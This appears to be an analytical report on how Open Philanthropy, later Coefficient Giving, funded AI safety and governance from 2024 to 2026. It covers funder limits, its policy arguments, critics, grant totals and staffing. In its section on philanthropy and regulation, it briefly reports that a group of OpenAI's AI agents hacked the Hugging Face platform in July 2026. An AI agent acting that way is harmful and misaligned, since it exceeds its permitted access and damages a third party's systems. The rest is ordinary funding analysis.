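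According to the October note on the governance call, the team had more promising applications than it could investigate, which suggests that good projects had not run out. By Berger's own reasoning about technical research, this was a reason to hire more governance staff, even in a bad year for legislation. He did admit that nobody at Open Philanthropy had clearly been responsible for AI information security, such as preventing the theft of model weights, and he thought it had probably been too slow to hire for this work. The call included security for model weights as an example of technical governance, so his two verdicts are less distinct than they look.

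### Spending faster, and the funder's limits

Transformative AI now seemed closer, and Berger left open whether to advise Good Ventures to spend significantly faster as a result. Tuna and Moskovitz meant to give away their fortune within their lifetimes, and Good Ventures was already approaching the rate this required. If transformative AI arrives within a few years, money saved for later decades will come too late to make its arrival safer. But spending faster is wasteful if the extra money goes to poor projects. A major consideration for Berger, though not the only one, was therefore the supply of cost-effective projects that could use more money quickly. He still expected AI's most likely effects to be "profoundly positive".

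Berger controlled neither the pace nor the range of causes. In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it was leaving several "sub-causes", which together made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. By default it would also stop entering new causes in the near term. It cited its leaders' limited time and energy, and stressed that it, not Open Philanthropy's staff, had made the decision.

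Berger (2024), in *An update from Good Ventures*, passed on the news on 14 June and apologised to the grantees affected. He gave the possible moral status of digital minds (whether an AI system's interests could matter for their own sake) as an example of an area that staff had wanted to explore but Good Ventures would not fund. He warned that relying so heavily on one funder was a structural risk, especially for work on catastrophic risks. In the comments, he confirmed that some of the excluded work was "on the AI side", but did not list it. He repeated that Good Ventures had made the decision and had not deferred to Open Philanthropy in weighing the pros and cons. When a critic called the loss of valuable grants both non-trivial and huge, Berger accepted "non-trivial" but called "huge" a judgement call.

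Other donors could fill only part of the gap. Funders besides Good Ventures accounted for about 15% of the money that Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024, across all its causes. More than 20 philanthropists were interested in AI risk, but they declined most of the recommendations they received. Berger acknowledged in the review of 2024 that the distribution of grants had become a poorer guide to what Open Philanthropy's leaders would recommend without constraints. The public grants database had also become less useful, because it generally left out other donors' money.

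On 1 October 2025 Berger reported on the forum that Good Ventures had partly reversed its position. It would now support work on digital minds that Open Philanthropy recommended, and would consider, case by case, a wider range of proposals in right-of-centre AI policy and a few smaller areas. The change was timely for governance work because Republicans controlled the White House and both houses of Congress. Berger did not consider it a huge change, because Open Philanthropy was by then working with more donors who could fund what Good Ventures would not.

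## The essays of October 2025, the new name and the statements of 2026

Open Philanthropy published the last of three essays on AI safety a day after Berger reported that Good Ventures had partly changed its mind. The essays explained why Open Philanthropy funded the field, how it chose what to fund and why it wanted other donors to join. Berger wrote the first two with Emily Oehlsen, who had taken charge of the grants on AI and biosecurity earlier that year, and the third with Liz Givens. In 2024 Berger had based his case for governance grants on recent political events. He and Oehlsen now made an economic argument that did not depend on what legislatures did in a given year.

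### Market failure and the case for policy

In *Why We Fund Both Progress and Safety*, Berger and Oehlsen argued that philanthropy is most useful where markets and governments leave a gap. Companies have strong commercial reasons to make AI more capable but much weaker reasons to prevent a catastrophe, because the whole world would share the benefit of preventing one and no company could charge for it. Competition makes this worse. Many current and former employees of leading AI companies say they would prefer to move more cautiously but feel that rivals are speeding ahead anyway. Governments could change the incentives for every company at once, but they have been slow to respond.

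Chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, are a clear precedent. No company or country had a reason to stop producing them on its own, so governments had to act. Applied to AI, this argument supports regulation at least as strongly as it supports research grants. A grant that pays for a safety technique can't make a company use it when its competitors don't.

The argument does not show which rules to adopt, and Berger and Oehlsen gave several examples of safety rules that did harm. American environmental reviews, for instance, began in response to pollution and now often delay clean energy projects. *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* also quoted Muehlhauser's old doubts about regulation. Berger and Oehlsen were typically sceptical of rules that would not reduce the worst risks, and often found proposals aimed at smaller harms too restrictive. This is a franker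 answer to critics of the congressional fellowships than Berger gave in 2024, because he now openly gave everyday harms a lower priority.

Their examples of valuable policy work included "if-then" commitments, under which a company must have a particular safeguard ready if its model shows a particular dangerous ability. They also listed safety standards from the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body), research on international institutions, a bipartisan bill in Congress called the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, and California's SB 53. They had funded only some of this work and did not say which, so the list is better evidence of Berger's policy preferences than of his grants. None of the three essays gives a figure for governance funding.

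### Why policy groups need several donors

In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Berger and Givens explained why a shortage of donors especially hurts governance work. A charity can hand out the same bed nets whoever pays for them, but a policy group's funders affect who will listen to it. Conservative groups benefit from recognisably conservative donors, and groups working on European policy from European ones. Many of Open Philanthropy's top grantees also wanted only a minority of their money to come from any one source.

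Berger and Givens claimed that they could typically offer outside donors grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety funding (the least valuable grants it would still make). They published no calculation, but the claim could be true because grantees limit how much money they accept from Good Ventures.

Suppose a policy group refuses to take more than half its budget from Good Ventures. Each dollar from someone else then allows Good ventures to give another dollar. If a dollar does v units of good at this group and 1 unit in Good Ventures' marginal grant, the outside dollar does v units directly and also moves a Good Ventures dollar from the marginal grant to the group, which adds v − 1, for a total of 2v − 1. A group 1.5 times as good as the marginal grant gives the outside donor a return of 2, and a group three times as good gives a return of 5. When v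 is 1, the return is also 1, so matching only helps if the group is better than the marginal grant.

The claim is most plausible for policy groups, where a donor's identity can prevent a good project from getting money. But the estimate comes from an organisation that was inviting donors of $250,000 a year or more to contact it.

Their evidence that the whole field lacked money was weaker. They estimated that philanthropy for climate mitigation, at $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, was about 20 times as large as philanthropy for AI safety in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety, whereas the estimate in the governance call was under $200 million a year. The definitions may differ, but the organisation's staff evidently had no settled figure. Donors also can't tell from the comparison with climate whether the next dollar would do more good in AI, because that depends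 on which projects remain unfunded.

### The renamed AI programme and its critics

On 15 October 2025 Open Philanthropy changed the name of its AI programme from Potential Risks from Advanced AI to Navigating Transformative AI. In *AI Program Update* (2025), staff explained that some people had wrongly concluded from its grants that it opposed AI development or technology in general. The "vast majority" of the work would still aim to prevent catastrophes, and governance would remain part of the programme, alongside technical research and training. The new name also allowed for grants to help realise AI's benefits.

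Criticism continued in November, when David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, attacked what he called a "Doomer Industrial Complex". According to Fortune (2025), he claimed that Open Philanthropy's "propaganda money" had reshaped the American debate. As evidence, he cited polling in which 83% of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. Open Philanthropy replied that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage the risks and realise the benefits.

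The polling is poor evidence for the charge, because China and the United States differ in many ways besides Open Philanthropy's grants. But Sacks had a point about the aim, since Berger and Oehlsen had said they valued public awareness of AI's risks and good journalism about AI.

Similar attacks followed in 2026. Nathan Leamer, who runs the advocacy group Build American AI, told the New York Post about a "huge ecosystem pushing AI doomerism with zero regard for the consequences". The Post also cited a report that a network of donors centred on Coefficient Giving had already spent $5.9 billion. The technology blog Pixel Envy, in *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, called the Post's account deceptive. By that account, about $611 million, roughly a tenth of the total, went to candidates, political groups and AI safety organisations.

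### What the organisation's new name changed

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and turned its programmes, including the one on AI, into funds that several donors could support. In the announcement (Coefficient Giving, 2025), Berger called AI safety and governance "classic cases for philanthropic investment", because companies gain from advancing the technology while other people bear much of the risk.

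The organisation directed more than $1 billion in 2025. Over $200 million of that, or about a fifth, came from donors other than Good Ventures, up from about 15% in 2024. These figures cover all causes. The two large shared funds Berger described were for reducing lead poisoning and for economic growth.

A shared fund also doesn't suit governance well, because a policy group that needs visibly conservative or European donors gains little if their money arrives through Coefficient Giving. Berger and Givens had said that they usually worked with AI donors by advising them on independent gifts. The new structure kept that option, offering individual lists of grants in areas where a variety of funders is especially important.

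### The letter of March 2026

Berger replaced the usual annual review with a more personal document, Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), published on 12 March. He wrote that he had always been glad that colleagues worked on AI risk, but had at first doubted that the work was as important or tractable as they thought. He had also half expected AI progress to slow in each of the last few years, but it had not, and he was struck by how much more accurate people with "short AGI timelines" had been than he was. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people.) He now saw continued fast progress as the default, though he noted that projecting recent growth into the future is also how investment bubbles form.

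Berger reported that the technical programme had caught up after its slow start. Its grants rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, spread over more than 200 projects. The open call for research and a quicker approval process had helped. More capable models had made safety experiments easier, so the main shortages were now of money and people.

Berger gave no such account of AI governance, which he mentioned only as a field in which early grantees had done important work. He had called progress on policy disappointing a year earlier, but did not say whether it had since improved.

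He also warned that total AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026. Grantmakers had limited time, which they could use to enlarge grants to existing organisations or to help start new ones. Starting an organisation takes far more work per dollar at first but may allow much larger grants later. Berger's example was MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. It was a side project of some students when it received its first $250,000 in 2019, and it now takes around 100 people at a time, several times a year. Berger disclosed that his wife had recently joined its staff. One example chosen in hindsight can't show how often new organisations succeed like this, but it explains why he would accept slower growth in giving for a year.

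The organisation planned to hire about 70 people in 2026, across all its causes. Ajeya Cotra, Tom Davidson and Joe Carlsmith, three long-serving staff who worked on broad AI strategy, had left. Berger was glad that other organisations could now support such research, but he increasingly needed people who could turn it into funding plans. A theoretical paper on using AI for safety research, for instance, does not specify which grants to make. He was considering offering higher salaries, because some candidates could earn millions of dollars a year at AI companies.

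### A billion dollars for AI safety

Within six months events had overtaken Berger's warning. In September 2026 the head of the AI and biosecurity grants reported, in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), that Coefficient Giving was on track to commit over $1 billion that year to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding. It had committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. Together with Berger's letter, the post gives the following amounts, in millions of dollars:

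| Year | Technical AI safety | Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 46 | 168 | 30 |
| 2025 | 157 | 351 | 65 |
| 2026 | not published | over 1,000 expected | over 150 by September |

If both documents count grants in the same way, security and fieldbuilding received about $122 million in 2024 and $194 million in 2025. Neither sum is the total for governance, because fieldbuilding includes training for technical researchers and it is unclear from the post where policy grants belong. The billion probably includes some work useful to governments. For example, Muehlhauser was one of two staff who recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI.

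*AI safety funder bulletin*, an outside digest of the field's funders from the summer of 2026, estimated Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants at about $400 million in 2025. This does not settle the matter, because its compiler added up public grants from two funds, one of which also pays for work on other catastrophic risks. The extra $49 million may therefore have nothing to do with governance.

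Staff changes are better evidence that the organisation's ambitions in policy were growing. In July 2026 Caleb Watney became its first managing director of public policy, responsible for American AI policy, government relations and the fund for economic growth. Watney had co-founded the Institute for Progress, a think tank that promotes science and innovation, and his appointment fits Berger's argument that progress and safety belong together. Muehlhauser had helped recruit Watney so that Muehlhauser's own team could concentrate on broader AI governance and on policy abroad, according to Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026). Watney was already hiring his own team.

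The other half of the organisation had also taken up AI policy. According to Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026), a call for proposals on global health in an era of transformative AI offered $10 million to $30 million for research, policy development and other work, with particular attention to people in poorer countries. A full count of governance spending should therefore include grants from both portfolios.

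### Philanthropy before regulation

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving had helped to start and still funded, was one of the two main organisations that OpenAI brought in to investigate. In an interview with Semafor's Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Berger said this kind of expertise would not exist without philanthropy. He said governments move too slowly to build it in time, and "you don't necessarily want" companies regulating themselves. Government AI safety institutes existed, but had struggled to keep staff.

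He added that regulators could later hire the people philanthropy had trained. Critics of the fellowships had complained about something similar in 2023, when the fellows' salaries came from a donor, though a regulator's employees answer to the government. The Redwood case is good evidence that early grants can create technical skill useful in an emergency. It is weaker evidence for governance grants, because OpenAI asked for Redwood's help and no law had to require the investigation.

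The political theorist Rob Reich pressed Berger on the legitimacy of such influence in July, at an event organised by Asterisk, a magazine that Coefficient Giving funds. In *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Reich argued that large-scale philanthropy directs private wealth towards public influence, and that the danger grows when a donor tries to change public policy. He would accept donors who pay for long experiments and then ask a legislature to adopt the results.

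Berger saw large gifts as an extension of ordinary charity, in which people act on their own idea of the good. He thought Reich's demand for public justification left too little room for individual freedom. Philanthropy can also help people who are poorly represented in elections, such as malaria patients abroad or those who would move to a city if it built more homes.

This defence applies only partly to AI governance, because a catastrophe would harm American voters as well as foreigners and future generations, who can't vote on American AI policy. Berger's point about slow governments fits better, and it is compatible with Reich's view as long as legislatures remain free to reject what the experts propose.

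Future funding raises a related problem, because Berger expected historically large increases in AI safety giving, much of it from people who had grown rich from AI. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) linked this increase to the planned stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI. Smith described Coefficient Giving as a favourite of Anthropic's executives, but Berger said it was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and had no personal stake in the rivalry between the companies. In October Coefficient Giving announced that it would normally donate any shares it gained from investing in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation. That removes a direct financial interest, but a donor's fortune could still depend on how strictly governments regulate AI.

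### The commitments to GiveWell

Health spending grew just as quickly. In *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025), published in December, Berger and Otis Reid, who led the GHW portfolio, announced $175 million for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026. They expected this to be a little over 10% of the year's giving. By July 2026 they had raised the amount to $1 billion, about as much as the organisation expected to commit to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding.

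Those two sums alone exceed the $2 billion that Smith reported Coefficient Giving was on track to give in 2026. Berger told Smith that the organization had already spent more than twice as much as in the previous year, so $2 billion was probably too low. Committed money can also be paid out later. GiveWell expected its grants from all donors to approach or exceed $1 billion that year, according to *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026).

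The size of the health commitment is consistent with Berger being as concerned about AI as before. Besides the expected growth in funding, he and Reid gave AI as a secondary reason for spending faster. They argued that if transformative AI arrives safely and makes the world far richer, poor countries will need less health aid later, so a fixed health budget does more good if spent now. Coefficient Giving noted that the two disagreed about when such AI would arrive. They called the increase a one-off surge, whereas the AI team planned to keep expanding for as long as it found good projects.

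*Eric Dalva's quick takes* called the billion for GiveWell a mistake, because grants for AI, biosecurity or American democracy would probably do more good over ten years. A reply pointed out that the organisation had far more than this to give away, so the health money might not have come at the expense of AI. GiveWell can also distribute large sums with little extra work for Coefficient Giving, while the AI team named staff time as the main limit on its impact. Cutting the GiveWell commitment would therefore not have led to a matching increase in good AI governance grants, at least in 2026. The objection is stronger over several years, because money saved now could pay for AI work once there are enough people to assess it.

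Berger acknowledged in his March letter that some budget decisions still involved trade-offs between the two portfolios. By November Coefficient Giving had announced new funds, senior appointments and its policy on shares. Its posts since September do not include a result of the allocation review that Berger had promised by the end of 2026, or a total for AI governance.
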